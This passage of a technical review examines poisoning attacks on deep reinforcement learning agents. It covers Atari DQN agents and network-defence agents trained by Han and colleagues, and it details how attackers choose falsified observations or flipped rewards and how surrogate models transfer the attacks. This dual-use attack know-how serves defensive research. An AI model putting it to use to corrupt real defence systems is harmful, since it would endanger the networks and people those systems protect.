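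Behzadan and Hsu do not show the intermediate steps, and the result does not seem to follow. Under an attack with constant p, the share of clean experience falls from 100% to 1 − p as the buffer turns over and then stays there, whether p is 0.1 or 0.9. They end up with a majority rule, in which clean samples must outnumber false ones. Their experiment also departs from the assumptions, because the agent used prioritised replay, which does not sample uniformly.

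There is no strong reason to expect the same threshold everywhere. The threshold of about 0.63 in the earlier worked example depended entirely on the gaps between the values in that example. A much lower p is enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions, but if one action is far better than the other, the ranking may hold at any p. A game contains states of both kinds. The data from Breakout, Pong and pole balancing fit any threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 equally well, including one half.

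An experiment on a different kind of agent suggests that recovery is possible even under constant attack. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, trained an agent to play Pong with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm. They then continued its training while perturbing every frame (in effect, p = 1.0) with either random noise or the gradient-sign method. The agent regained good performance and afterwards withstood gradient-sign perturbations larger than those it had trained on.

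Several differences could explain why this agent coped and the DQN agents did not. A3C has no replay buffer, so the agent does not keep training on experience from before the attack. It also samples its actions from learned probabilities, whereas a DQN always takes its highest-rated action unless it is exploring. Huang and colleagues found that fully trained A3C policies seemed to resist perturbations better than DQN policies. Kos and Song do not say whether they recalculated the perturbations as the agent's weights changed. If they did not, a given frame would have been altered in the same way each time, and the agent could have learned to recognize the altered frames.

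### When to attack matters as well as how often

Kos and Song attacked an agent that had finished training and let it learn under perturbation only in the retraining experiment, although Behzadan and Munir credit them with showing that an intermittent attack can disrupt learning. Kos and Song also used a trained agent to compare adversarial perturbations with random noise, though Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey presents that comparison as an attack on training.

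Kos and Song's findings about timing are still relevant. When no pixel changed by more than 0.001, perturbing only every tenth frame did the agent little harm. Calculating a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between did as much harm as calculating one for every frame. An attacker too slow to compute a new perturbation for each frame can therefore still attack every frame.

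The most effective intermittent attack perturbed only the frames in which the agent's value estimate was above a set level, meaning that the agent predicted it would score soon. This attack used about 120 perturbations per episode, compared with 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, and did far more damage.

Behzadan and Munir's attacker perturbs randomly chosen frames, so p measures only how often it attacks. Since it has access to the weights, it could instead use the value estimates to attack only at the most important moments. A DQN agent that recovers from random attacks at p = 0.4 might not recover from well-timed ones at p = 0.2. False observations concentrated in a few important states could also outnumber the clean ones for those states in the replay buffer, even if they are rare overall. None of these studies tested a timed attack on a DQN agent during training.

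### Random actions or noisy weights

In December 2017 Behzadan and Munir compared ε-greedy and NoisyNet exploration at p = 0.2 and 0.4. The ε-greedy agents lost less of their score before they began to recover, but the NoisyNet agents began to recover after fewer iterations. Behzadan and Munir interpreted this as better robustness in the ε-greedy agents and better resilience in the NoisyNet agents. In a later test where the attacker perturbed every observation, the ε-greedy agents scored higher in every case.

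Behzadan and Munir hypothesize that the ε-greedy agents did better in this test because they took longer to reach the turning point and so met more perturbed observations, but they say this needs testing. The explanation is doubtful because both kinds of agent kept training under attack after the turning point. If their runs were equally long, both kinds met about the same number of perturbed observations at any given p.

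Behzadan and Munir's 2018 study of noisy weights suggests the opposite. NoisyNet agents lost less performance than ordinary ones, even when the attacker had full access to the trained network. The black-box results alone might only mean that perturbations made on a replica transfer poorly to noisy weights, but the full-access attacks did not rely on transfer. The limit on pixel changes was practically the same in both years, so it cannot explain the opposite results.

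Two other differences might explain why the 2017 and 2018 results disagree. The studies used different games, and the 2018 test used agents that had trained without an attack, whereas the 2017 comparison focused on agents that had trained under one. Chance could also explain the disagreement, because the 2018 study had only two agents of each kind per game. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, repeats the 2017 finding that ε-greedy agents are more robust to attacks on training, but the evidence does not support ranking one kind of agent above another in general.

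Behzadan and Hsu designed their exploration scheme, which favours the most harmful actions, to reduce the experience needed for training. They argue that perturbing all states with equal probability wastes experience, because a wrong action does great harm in some states and almost none in others. Training with their scheme converged in far fewer samples than training under attack at p = 0.2 or 0.4. An attacker trained against the resulting policy had not settled on a strategy after 100,000 iterations, whereas one facing an ordinary policy had done so after about 90,000. The scheme prepares an agent for the consequences of wrong actions, but it does not correct the false values that enter the buffer during an attack.

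### Agents that trained under attack meet a stronger attacker

In the December 2017 tests, the attacker used the same method and limit as in training. An agent that does well in such a test may have learned to handle that method and little else. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a stronger attack.

They trained double DQN agents with prioritised replay on four Atari games for six million frames. For one group, they used Behzadan and Munir's approach of attacking half of the frames during training. They then tested every agent with projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps and recalculates the most harmful direction each time, whereas the gradient-sign method takes one big step. They limited the total change to any pixel to 1/255, so the perturbations were no larger than those used in 2017.

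Average scores over 50 episodes in three of the games, from Zhang and colleagues:

| Agent | Pong, clean | Pong, attacked | Freeway, clean | Freeway, attacked | BankHeist, clean | BankHeist, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.0 | −21.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 1308.4 | 56.4 |
| Half of frames attacked in training | 10.1 | −21.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 1126.0 | 9.4 |
| SA-DQN (with convex relaxation) | 21.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1235.4 | 1232.4 |

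Training under attack gave no protection in Pong or Freeway, and in BankHeist the agent trained this way did worse under attack than an ordinary one. In the fourth game, RoadRunner, the agent scored about 22,900 on clean frames and 14 under attack. These results contradict the claim that training under perturbation makes DQN agents more robust, at least against an attacker that isn't limited to one gradient step. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues, also reports that even the best defences for neural networks in general may fail against more sophisticated attacks, and that adversarial training takes a lot of computing power.

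Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the frames, a proportion in the range that Behzadan and Munir left untested. Their scores on clean frames are therefore relevant to the recovery threshold. The Pong agent won by about ten points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6, so it had neither fully recovered nor collapsed. This suggests that performance may decline gradually around p = 0.5. The comparison is loose, however, because Zhang and colleagues used a different DQN variant and a fixed amount of training.

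Other algorithms can perform much worse at the same attack rate. Zhang and colleagues also used PPO, a method that adjusts a policy directly, to train agents to control simulated robots. In a hopping task, an agent trained with half of its steps under attack scored 174 on clean observations, compared with about 3,170 for one trained without attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if an attacker can disguise any state as any other, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, which may help explain why DQN agents fail under constant attack. In their example, which has three states, two actions and a discount of 0.99, the best ordinary policy is worth 100 without an attack and 0 under one, because the attacker can make the agent take the wrong action every time. A policy that picks its action by tossing a coin is worth 50 in both cases, since its choice does not depend on what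 it sees. A DQN agent that has stopped exploring cannot adopt such a policy because it always takes its highest-rated action. With a limit of 0.004 per pixel, the attacker has much less freedom than in the example, but the proof shows that a value-based agent may sometimes have no good policy to recover to.

### Why their defence does not solve the training problem

Zhang and colleagues' own agent, SA-DQN (state-adversarial DQN), learns to keep its choice of action stable under small changes to the observation. For each state s in a training batch, let a* be the action with the highest value. The method adds this penalty to the usual loss:

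max { max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

Here ŝ ranges over every observation within the permitted distance of s, and c is a small positive constant. The expression in square brackets is positive if some permitted perturbation would give another action a higher value than a*. Training reduces it until the value of a* exceeds that of every other action by a margin of c under the worst perturbation. One version searches for that perturbation by gradient steps. Another, shown in the table, uses convex relaxation to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any permitted perturbation. For Pong, this guaranteed that no change within 1/255 would alter the agent's action in any frame of the test games.

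But the penalty compares perturbed observations with the true state s, so the agent needs clean observations while it trains. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, point out that this assumption fails when the training observations are already noisy. If an attacker has replaced s with s + δ, SA-DQN will train the agent to keep choosing whatever action looks best in the false state. SA-DQN is a defence against attacks on the trained agent, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it against poisoning.

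### Noise throughout training

Sun and colleagues perturbed observations throughout training, which partly fills the gap left by the late start in 2017. They compared DQN with two distributional agents, C51 and QRDQN, which estimate the probabilities of different returns instead of only the average return. Both still choose the action with the highest average return. C51 represents the probabilities as a histogram, and QRDQN represents them as a set of quantiles.

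Their attacker used projected gradient descent with three steps. They measured how much of its undisturbed score each agent kept, averaged over 200 runs for CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and three runs for Breakout:

| Task and size of perturbation | DQN | QRDQN | C51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, smaller | 34.8% | 26.0% | 75.6% |
| CartPole, larger | 18.6% | 24.8% | 70.6% |
| Breakout, smaller | 29.8% | 107.1% | 61.0% |
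| Breakout, larger | about 0% | 132.6% | 6.3% |

The DQN results agree with the 2017 failures at p = 1.0. In Breakout, DQN agents kept less than a third of their score under the smaller perturbation and lost almost all of it under the larger. The size of the perturbations is unclear because Sun and colleagues give 0.0005 and 0.001 beside the results, but 0.005 and 0.01 in their description of the set-up. If the first pair is correct, a DQN agent collapses under a quarter of the change that Behzadan and Munir allowed, but if the second is correct, the attack was somewhat stronger than theirs.

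Enough random noise can have the same effect. In Breakout, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 also reduced DQN's score to about zero, while QRDQN kept 73% of its score and C51 kept 89%.

Sun and colleagues explain the advantage of distributional agents by the way each loss responds to a change in the input. DQN minimises a squared error, and the gradient of that error with respect to the state's features grows with the size of the error. Noise without a limit can therefore produce gradients without a limit. For C51 the corresponding gradient is

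Σ (pᵢ − fᵢ) wᵢ, summed over the bins of the histogram

where pᵢ is the target probability for bin i, fᵢ is the predicted one and wᵢ is that bin's weight vector. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so if there are k bins and no weight vector is longer than l, the gradient cannot exceed k·l, however large the noise.

The results only partly fit this argument. The argument covers C51, but C51 kept only 6% of its score under the larger perturbation in Breakout. QRDQN did best there, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not extend to the distance measure QRDQN uses. The argument is also strongest when the noise is unlimited, whereas these attackers worked within tight limits. Distributional agents are not safer in every case, since QRDQN did worse than DQN on CartPole under the smaller perturbation. The scores above 100% in Breakout may have occurred because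 the noise helped the agent explore, as Sun and colleagues suggest for a similar result with random noise, but with three runs they may also be luck.

These percentages may overstate what a man in the middle could do to a DQN agent. In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues perturbed only the current state in each update and left the next state clean, but an agent uses a man in the middle's false observation as the current state in one update and the next state in another. When Sun and colleagues perturbed both states in Breakout, training was more stable than when they perturbed either one alone, and DQN agents settled at a level that depended on the strength of the perturbation instead of diverging. Perturbing only the next state, which corrupts the training target, did more harm in Breakout than perturbing only the current state, though the reverse can be true in other tasks.

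They also prove a convergence result for a simpler learner, which estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy as a weighted sum of the state's features. If the same error affects a state wherever it appears, learning converges under the same condition as without noise. If the error affects only the current state or only the next one, convergence needs a further condition, which may not hold in a given task. The proof assumes that each state's error stays fixed during training, so it does not cover attackers like Behzadan and Munir's, who recalculate the perturbation whenever the network changes.

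## Attacking a network-defence agent with full access to its model

An agent that defends a computer network may observe a list of zeros and ones, rather than images, showing which machines are compromised and which links are on. In 2018 Han and colleagues, at the University of Melbourne and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, attacked such agents during training by flipping two readings at each step. When the attacker could read the model and falsify any machine's reading, the number of machines a DDQN agent saved fell from 21 to an average of 3.3.

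### The network and the agent's task

In an ordinary network, each switch has its own control unit, which makes the network slow to reconfigure. Software-defined networking moves that control into a central program, the controller, which monitors the whole network and sets how the switches forward traffic. This suits a learning agent, which can read the network's state and act on the network through one interface. Han and colleagues used OpenDaylight, an open-source controller, on a network emulated in software.

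The network has 48 links and 32 nodes, which are split into four subnets. At the start, the attacker holds nodes 1.5, 2.7 and 3.6 (the first digit gives the subnet). Its goal is to reach a critical server attached to node 3.8. It spreads by a fixed rule, taking a node only if that node is closer to the backbone that joins the subnets, in the backbone itself, or in the server's subnet. It must take every node along its path.

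The agent observes one bit for each node, where 1 means compromised, and one for each link, where 1 means on. That makes 80 bits, which can form about 10²⁴ different states, far too many for a table of Q-values. At each step the agent chooses one of 68 actions:

- isolate and patch one of the 32 nodes
- reconnect one of the 32 nodes and its links
- place the critical server at one of three locations
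- do nothing

Since it can isolate only one node per step while the attacker keeps spreading, the order in which it isolates nodes matters.

The reward depends on whether the attacker has reached the server, how many nodes can still communicate with it, how many nodes are compromised, whether the agent has moved the server, and whether the action was valid. (Isolating a node twice, for example, is invalid.) The 2018 paper gives no formula. A follow-up on a larger network by Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, gives one with much the same ingredients. The reward is −1 if the server is compromised or the action is invalid, and otherwise

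r = 1 − α (U/N) βᵗ − C r_c βᵗ − M r_m

Here N is the number of nodes, U is the number that cannot reach the server, and C is the number newly compromised at step t. M is 1 if the agent moves the server and 0 if not. r_c and r_m are the penalties for losing a node and moving the server. The constants α and β are at least 1, and a β above 1 penalises the same losses more heavily the later they occur. Isolating a node can stop the attacker but raises U, so the agent has to contain the attack while isolating as few nodes as it can.

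### A detector without false alarms

The agent relies on a detection system that finds 90% of compromised nodes and never raises a false alarm. Before any poisoning, it will sometimes see a compromised node as clean but never a clean node as compromised. The exact detection rate seems to matter little, since Han and colleagues found similar results in the larger network with any rate of about 75% or more.

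The assumption that there are no false alarms is harder to accept. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a study of simulated network defence, a defence agent called Vejde had an average return of about −6,500 with accurate readings and about −62,500 with random false readings at a rate of 1%. Doing nothing scored about −81,000. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested a version of Vejde in a more realistic environment. The agent did better than a hand-written rule, but the paper describes the approach as far from practical for a real organisation because it is so sensitive to false alerts. Both studies concern errors that reach an agent after training, not poisoned training. They suggest that a defence agent can fail badly without any attacker choosing the errors, so an experiment that starts with no false alarms may overstate how well the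 undisturbed agent would do in practice.

### What the agents learn without an attack

Han and colleagues trained two agents, one with DDQN and one with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), the algorithm Kos and Song used for their Pong agent. In A3C, several copies of the agent explore at the same time and update one shared network. The updates raise the probability of actions that turn out better than the network's estimate for the state.

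Both agents learned to protect the server with four isolations. The DDQN agent isolated nodes 3.6, 1.3, 2.2 and 2.1, in that order, and preserved 21 nodes, which stayed clean and could still reach the server. The A3C agent isolated 1.5, 3.3, 2.2 and 2.1 and preserved 20. Neither agent moved the server.

### Choosing which two readings to flip

When an action has moved the network into a new state s′, the attacker of the DDQN agent proceeds as follows:

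1. It finds the action a′ that the agent's network rates highest in the true state s′.
2. It takes each compromised node in turn, marks it as clean, computes the new Q-value of a′, and restores the true reading.
3. It does the same for each clean node, marking it as compromised.
4. It keeps the one false negative and the one false positive that lowered the value of a′ most, applies both, and passes the result to the agent.

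This takes one evaluation of the agent's neural network for each of the 32 nodes, plus one to find a′. The attacker needs only the current network's Q-values for states it chooses, not gradients. Against the A3C agent, it minimises the probability of the preferred action instead of its value. The attacker does not change the 48 link readings.

For example, suppose a network has one compromised node, A, and one clean node, B. In the true state, the agent rates "isolate A" highest.

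| What the agent observes | Value of "isolate A" |
|---|---|
| The true state | 0.8 |
| A clean (false negative) | 0.1 |
| B compromised (false positive) | 0.5 |
| Both false readings | −0.2 |

The attacker marks A as clean, notes 0.1 and restores the reading. It then marks B as compromised, notes 0.5 and restores that reading too. These are the only candidates, so it applies both, and the value of "isolate A" falls to −0.2.

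The attacker tests each flip with all the other readings left true, so it doesn't compute the combined value of −0.2 before making both flips. It can therefore miss the best pair, which means the published attack is not the strongest possible with two false readings. Suppose reporting another clean node, C, as compromised lowers the value only to 0.6 on its own, but to −0.5 when A is also reported as clean. The attacker still picks B, since 0.5 is below 0.6, and gets −0.2 instead of −0.5. Two flips can also partly cancel each other. Searching over pairs would avoid both problems and take only modest computation in a network of this size, which never has more than 256 pairs of one compromised and one clean node.

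The agent's next action depends on the values of its other options. If "isolate B" has a value of 0.6 in the false state, the agent isolates B, which loses a healthy node and leaves A free to spread. The training target for the previous action also falls. With a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.9, and ignoring the difference between DDQN's two networks, the target is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 instead of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The −0.2 does not enter the target. Once another action has a higher value than "isolate A", lowering the value of "isolate A" further changes neither the agent's choice nor the target.

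Han and colleagues describe the attacker's goal in two ways that are not quite equivalent. In their text, the attacker minimises the highest Q-value of any action in the false state, which would directly lower the training target. In their algorithm, the attacker takes the action that was best in the true state and minimises its value in the false state. This is the procedure described above, and it mainly changes what the agent does. In the example, an attacker following the text would look for the false state whose best action has the lowest value, and might not choose a state in which "isolate B" is worth 0.6.

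The attack does not depend on anything specific to this network. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks*, Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen (2023) later reused this kind of state manipulation in a game between two learning agents.

### How much damage followed

Han and colleagues repeated each set of experiments 15 to 25 times, a clear improvement on the 2017 Pong result, which relied on a single curve. They sorted the attacks into those that had no effect, those that reduced the number of preserved nodes, and those that led to the loss of the critical server. They give exact averages only for the least restricted attack and show the others in charts.

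| Aim of the attack | Source of the Q-values or probabilities | Nodes open to falsification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Victim's own model | Any | 3.3 nodes preserved (DDQN), 4.9 (A3C) |
| Indiscriminate | Victim's own model | Two for false positives, any for false negatives | Weaker, but still fewer than half the usual number preserved |
| Indiscriminate | Victim's own model | Two for each | Weaker again, but still fewer than half the usual number preserved |
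| Indiscriminate | Surrogate, same or different algorithm | Two for each | Slightly weaker than with the victim's own model |
| Targeted | Victim's own model or surrogate | Two for each | More damage than indiscriminate attacks, especially to DDQN |
| Either, first three steps of each episode only | A3C surrogate against DDQN, victim's own model against A3C | Two for each | Weaker than attacking throughout, but still effective |

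A node counts as preserved only if it can reach an uncompromised server, so a run that loses the server presumably counts as zero. An average of 3.3 preserved nodes may therefore not reflect a typical run, because most runs could have preserved none and a few almost all.

It is also unclear how much of the damage would have outlasted the attack. Han and colleagues say the poisoned models took worse actions, but they do not state whether the agents saw true or false readings when the preserved nodes were counted. If the readings were still false, some of the loss came from misleading the agent during the count, not from what it had learned. The researchers also do not report stopping the attack and letting an agent retrain, so there is no evidence on recovery from this experiment. In the unrestricted version, the attacker falsified every new state, which corresponds to p = 1.0 in the Atari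 experiments, where DQN agents did not recover.

The 2018 paper also does not compare the chosen flips with random ones. Han and colleagues mention such a comparison in 2019, from unpublished preliminary experiments. They tried falsifying states at random, tampering with a small share of the rewards, choosing false states to minimise the agent's rewards, and choosing false states to suppress its best action. The last worked best. They add that random noise was not effective in their setting, unlike in some other work on deep reinforcement learning. They give no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the gap was.

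### Limiting the nodes

An attacker who flips two readings per step may still need to falsify readings from many different nodes over an episode, which Han and colleagues considered unrealistic. They counted how often the unrestricted attack had picked each node and found that it relied on some much more than others. They then limited the attacker to two nodes for false positives and two for false negatives.

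The false negatives could only be at nodes 2.7 and 3.6 against the DDQN agent, and at nodes 2.7 and 1.5 against A3C. The attacker holds all of these nodes from the start, and each pair includes the node that the agent isolates first when nobody interferes (3.6 for DDQN and 1.5 for A3C). Hiding nodes that the attacker already held was apparently the most useful falsification.

The false positives were at nodes 3.5 and 4.1 for DDQN, and at 1.3 and 3.5 for A3C. For DDQN, 3.4 was chosen more often than 4.1, but Han and colleagues used 4.1 because they thought an attacker was unlikely to be able to falsify both 3.4 and 3.5, which are in the server's subnet and connect directly to the target node. Nodes beside the server may have been chosen often because a false alarm there leads the agent to isolate the node, which cuts the server off from part of the network, but Han and colleagues do not report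 which wrong actions the agents took.

Restricting the false negatives weakened the attack more than restricting the false positives. One reason may be that the attacker can hide a node only while it is compromised. Once the agent has isolated and patched nodes 2.7 and 3.6, a DDQN attacker with this restriction has nothing left to hide, whereas nodes 3.5 and 4.1 may stay clean for much longer, leaving them open to false alarms. Han and colleagues noticed a similar effect in the larger network, where shorter lists of nodes also reduced the number of steps the attacker could poison in each episode. However, the researchers limited false positives first and then added the limit on false negatives, without testing the reverse order, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of each.

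Agents may also adapt more easily to a restricted attack. With two nodes of each kind, the attacker has at most four combinations to choose from in any state, and the agent could in principle learn that a clean reading at 3.6 is unreliable. The results only weakly support this idea, since agents under the restricted attack still preserved fewer than half as many nodes as agents that were not attacked.

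### What access to the model adds

For the black-box attacks, Han and colleagues trained several DDQN and A3C agents as surrogates, whose networks had a different number of hidden layers from the victim's. These surrogates could protect the server themselves. The attacker used a surrogate's Q-values or action probabilities to choose the false readings for the victim. This worked almost as well as using the victim's own model, even when the surrogate used the other algorithm, so Han and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer between DDQN and A3C.

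This result is stronger than the 2017 work on trained Atari agents would suggest, where adversarial examples made on a different algorithm generally did less harm. But the network experiment made transfer easier in a way the comparison doesn't show. Every black-box attack used the restricted lists of nodes, which came from unrestricted attacks on a model the attacker could read. The black-box attacker therefore started with the most important result of white-box access. It needed the surrogate only to choose between two nodes for each false reading, and a random choice would often have picked the same node as the victim's model.

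The attack weakened only slightly when the attacker used a surrogate instead of the victim's model, with the same four nodes available in both cases. It weakened much more when the attacker kept the victim's model throughout but could no longer choose freely among all the nodes. In this network, control over the right nodes therefore mattered more than reading the model at each step.

Han and colleagues did not test a black-box attacker who could falsify any node, or one who had to work out which four to control. Without those tests, we can't tell how much white-box access helps an attacker find the right nodes. An attacker might manage without it for the false negatives, because it knows which nodes it holds. It could also guess from the network map that nodes beside the server are important, and in this experiment it knew the whole map. The targeted attacks give less reason to think so,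 because their most frequent false negatives were nodes 1.5 and 2.1 against DDQN and nodes 4.1 and 2.4 against A3C, and only node 1.5 was compromised at the start.

The two kinds of error also require different abilities from the attacker. Malware on a compromised machine might plausibly produce a false negative by hiding itself. To produce a false positive, the attacker must get an uncompromised machine reported as compromised, which probably means interfering with the detection system or its messages to the controller. Han and colleagues assume the attacker has both abilities without demonstrating either.

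In the 2017 Pong attack, the surrogate learned alongside its victim. Here the attacker finished training its surrogate beforehand and did not need to follow the victim's changing weights. A fixed surrogate always disguises the same true state in the same way. An agent could learn to see through these disguises if no two states looked alike, but when the compromise of 3.6 is hidden, the state can look the same as one in which 3.6 is clean.

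### Suppressing the right action

Early in training, the agent often prefers a bad action, so an indiscriminate attacker that suppresses the preferred action may waste its effort or even help the agent. The targeted attacker avoids this because it is assumed to know which actions a fully trained agent would take, which Han and colleagues call an extreme case. The targeted attack did more damage than the indiscriminate one, particularly to DDQN, and they attribute this to the extra knowledge.

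The black-box version again did about as well as the white-box one. A well-trained surrogate gives an attacker a good idea of the right actions, so the two kinds of attack differ less than they seem to. But the surrogate's plan will not always match the victim's. The undisturbed DDQN and A3C agents, for example, shared only two of their four isolations.

Han and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a specific wrong action at each step, and found this less effective than keeping it from the right one. Of the 68 available actions, 67 are wrong but only one is the attacker's choice, so flipping two bits may often be enough to prevent the right action but not to produce the chosen one. The Pong experiment left open whether an attacker can choose what an agent learns. Han and colleagues' result does not rule this out, but it suggests that steering an agent is harder than disrupting it.

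### Poisoning only the start of each episode

In the timed version, the attacker falsified readings only in the first three steps of each training episode. Han and colleagues tested both indiscriminate and targeted attacks with the restricted nodes. They attacked the DDQN agent using an A3C surrogate and the A3C agent using white-box access. The time limit weakened the attack in every case, but the attack remained effective.

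Even a limit of three falsified steps can cover most of the defence, because the undisturbed agents needed only four isolations to contain the attack. The algorithm falsifies the state that follows an action, so the agent chooses its first action of an episode from a true state. False readings in the next three observations then affect its second, third and fourth actions, when it would normally make the rest of its isolations. After that, much of the outcome may already be fixed.

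In the Atari experiments, by contrast, agents recovered when the attacker falsified 20% or 40% of frames at random. An attacker who falsifies only the start of a network-defence episode may change a similar or smaller share of the observations, depending on the episode's length, which Han and colleagues do not give. The damage in the network-defence experiment supports the suspicion that a well-timed attack on training needs fewer false observations than a random one. The researchers did not test this directly, because they did not compare attacks on the first three steps with attacks on three steps chosen at random.

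### Flipping the sign of rewards

Han and colleagues tried falsifying rewards before they tried falsifying states. Their attacker waits until the DDQN agent has drawn a batch of experiences for training, then changes a positive reward to a negative one, or the reverse, where this should most increase the agent's loss. It could alter between one and five experiences per training iteration and no more than 5% of all experiences. This attack requires more access than a man in the middle has, because the attacker must alter the training batch and compute gradients.

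The choice of experience follows from the loss. Let e be the error of one experience, meaning its training target minus the current estimate. Its contribution to the loss is e², and the derivative of e² with respect to the reward r is 2e. Flipping the sign of r lowers the target by 2r, so the change in the loss is

(e − 2r)² − e² = 4r(r − e)

Flipping the sign of the reward r always raises the squared error when r and the error e have opposite signs. For example, with r = 0.5 and e = −0.2, the squared error rises from 0.04 to 1.44. The attacker considers only such experiences and picks the one with the largest derivative. This rule is imperfect. Han and colleagues state that flipping the reward lowers the loss if r and e have the same sign, but by the formula this is true only if e is larger in size than r. The rule also doesn't account for the size of the reward, so the attacker can pick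 an experience with a large error and a reward close to zero, where flipping the sign changes almost nothing.

The attack raised the agent's cumulative loss, but the agent still learned the best actions, sometimes after a considerable delay. A higher loss does not necessarily change which action the agent rates highest. If an attacker flips the sign of a share q of the rewards for an action that always earns r, the average reward becomes (1 − 2q)r. When q is 5%, the average is 0.9r. If the attack affects all actions equally, every value shrinks by a tenth and their order stays the same. An attacker would have to flip more than half of an action's rewards to change the sign of their average, although a smaller share could reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal values.

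Later work also found that flipping a small share of rewards has little effect. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that agents learning from recorded data usually find a policy almost as good as they would without the attack when it inverts the rewards of fewer than half the states. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) allowed an attacker to flip rewards in 1% of training steps. On Hopper, a task in which a simulated robot learns to hop, an agent trained with the actor-critic method TD3 scored 3,157 under this attack and 3,502 without it.

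But false rewards can do great harm if the attacker chooses them differently. In the same task and with the same 1% of steps, Xu and colleagues reduced the score to 159, averaged over ten runs, by penalising the agent whenever its action was close to that of a randomly chosen policy. The agent learns to avoid those actions, and the attacker then rarely has to intervene. Flipping every reward would make the worst policy score best, but the attacker would have to keep doing it at every step. The penalties were also larger than typical flips. They could reach 25 per step, whereas flipping a typical reward would change it by about 8, since a good policy earns about 4 per step.

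The 2018 experiment therefore does not show that falsifying rewards is less harmful than falsifying states. Han and colleagues let their attacker falsify 5% of the rewards but, in the main experiments, every new state. They also aimed the reward attack at the loss and the state attack at the agent's choice of action. Either difference could explain why the reward attack only delayed learning while the state attack ruined it.

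### Raising rewards as a defence

Han and colleagues tried one defence. They call it adversarial training, although the defender changes the rewards and leaves the observations alone. Whenever the agent has chosen an action deliberately, not at random, and has received a positive reward, the defender replaces the reward r with

min(1.0, 1.05r)

When poisoning begins, the agent's preferred action is probably still a good one, and a positive reward is further evidence of this. The attacker is trying to turn the agent away from that action, so the defender adds a bonus to make it slightly more attractive. Random actions get no bonus because they don't reflect what the agent has learned.

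Han and colleagues tested this on the DDQN agent against the indiscriminate white-box attack with restricted nodes. They report that it made training much less vulnerable, but describe the results as preliminary. Without an attack, the agent with the bonus still learned the best actions, though perhaps more slowly.

It is surprising that such a small change helps so much, because raising every positive reward by 5% can raise the value of a course of action with only positive rewards by at most 5%. In the example of nodes A and B, the bonus might raise the value of "isolate A" in the true state from 0.8 to 0.84, while the two false readings lower it by a full point. The bonus could protect the agent where two actions are nearly tied. It also makes existing habits harder to dislodge, which is useful if the agent had learned good ones before the attack took hold.

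The bonus can also reinforce mistakes. Suppose the reward in the small network has the form given earlier, with α and β equal to 1 and a penalty of 0.1 for each newly compromised node. If four nodes cannot reach the server and the attacker compromises one more, the reward is 1 − 4/32 − 0.1, or about 0.78. If the agent has also isolated a healthy node by mistake, so that five cannot reach the server, the reward is about 0.74. Both rewards are positive and get the bonus, so the defender has no way to tell the mistake from the right action. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to induce mistakes that still earn positive rewards.

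Han and colleagues did not test such an attacker, although their review of classifier defences warns that many had failed against attackers who knew about the defence. They also did not test their defence on A3C or against unrestricted, targeted, black-box or timed attacks, and they report only one bonus size. They left the effect of the loss function for later work, along with a different form of adversarial training in which a second agent learns to cause disturbances while the first learns to withstand them. In 2019 they moved to a larger network and found that raising the rewards did not work well there.

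## Attacking with a partial view of the network, and undoing the false readings

In the 32-node experiments, even a black-box attacker knew the whole network map. A real intruder would more often know only the part it had explored. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Software-Defined Networking* (2019), Han, Hubczenko and colleagues gave the attacker a partial view of a larger network and found that it could still poison both DDQN and A3C agents. They also proposed the inversion defence, in which the defender looks for readings the attacker probably flipped and flips them back before the agent trains on them. This defence cut the share of runs in which the attacker took the critical server from almost 100% to under 30% on average. A 2020 revision of the study compares two attacker views.

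### What each side can see

The network has 100 nodes and 172 links. The agent sees all of them, so its observation has 272 bits, compared with 80 for the smaller network. The attacker sees either 34 nodes and 46 links, or 51 nodes and 80 links.

The attacker's view also limits where it can spread, because it can take a node only if it knows a link to that node from one it already holds. Without poisoning, the agents preserve 92 nodes against an attacker with the narrower view and 82 against one with the wider view. In the second case, both agents learn to isolate nodes 90, 53, 62, 22 and 31, in that order.

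In this black-box attack, the attacker trains a DDQN surrogate on the part of the network it can see and uses it against both the DDQN and the A3C agent. The surrogate cannot represent actions on nodes outside that part, but this limits the attack less than it might seem. The attacker moves only along links it knows, so isolating a node outside its view does not stop it. The victim's most important actions should therefore concern nodes the surrogate can represent. This would no longer hold if the attacker discovered new links as it spread, a case Han and colleagues leave to later work.

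They also don't consider a defender with a partial view of the network. The agent may miss some compromised nodes, but it always knows every node and link.

### Which readings the attacker can falsify

The attacker uses the same node-flipping method as before, with two limits. At each step it can add either one false positive and one false negative, or two of each. It can falsify readings only at nodes on two short lists, one for each kind of error.

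Han and colleagues built the lists as they had for the small network, by counting which nodes an attacker picked most often when it could choose freely. This time the attacker chose among the nodes it could see, and made one false positive and one false negative per step. The lists hold the top four, six or eight nodes for false positives and the top two for false negatives. A longer list for false negatives made no obvious difference.

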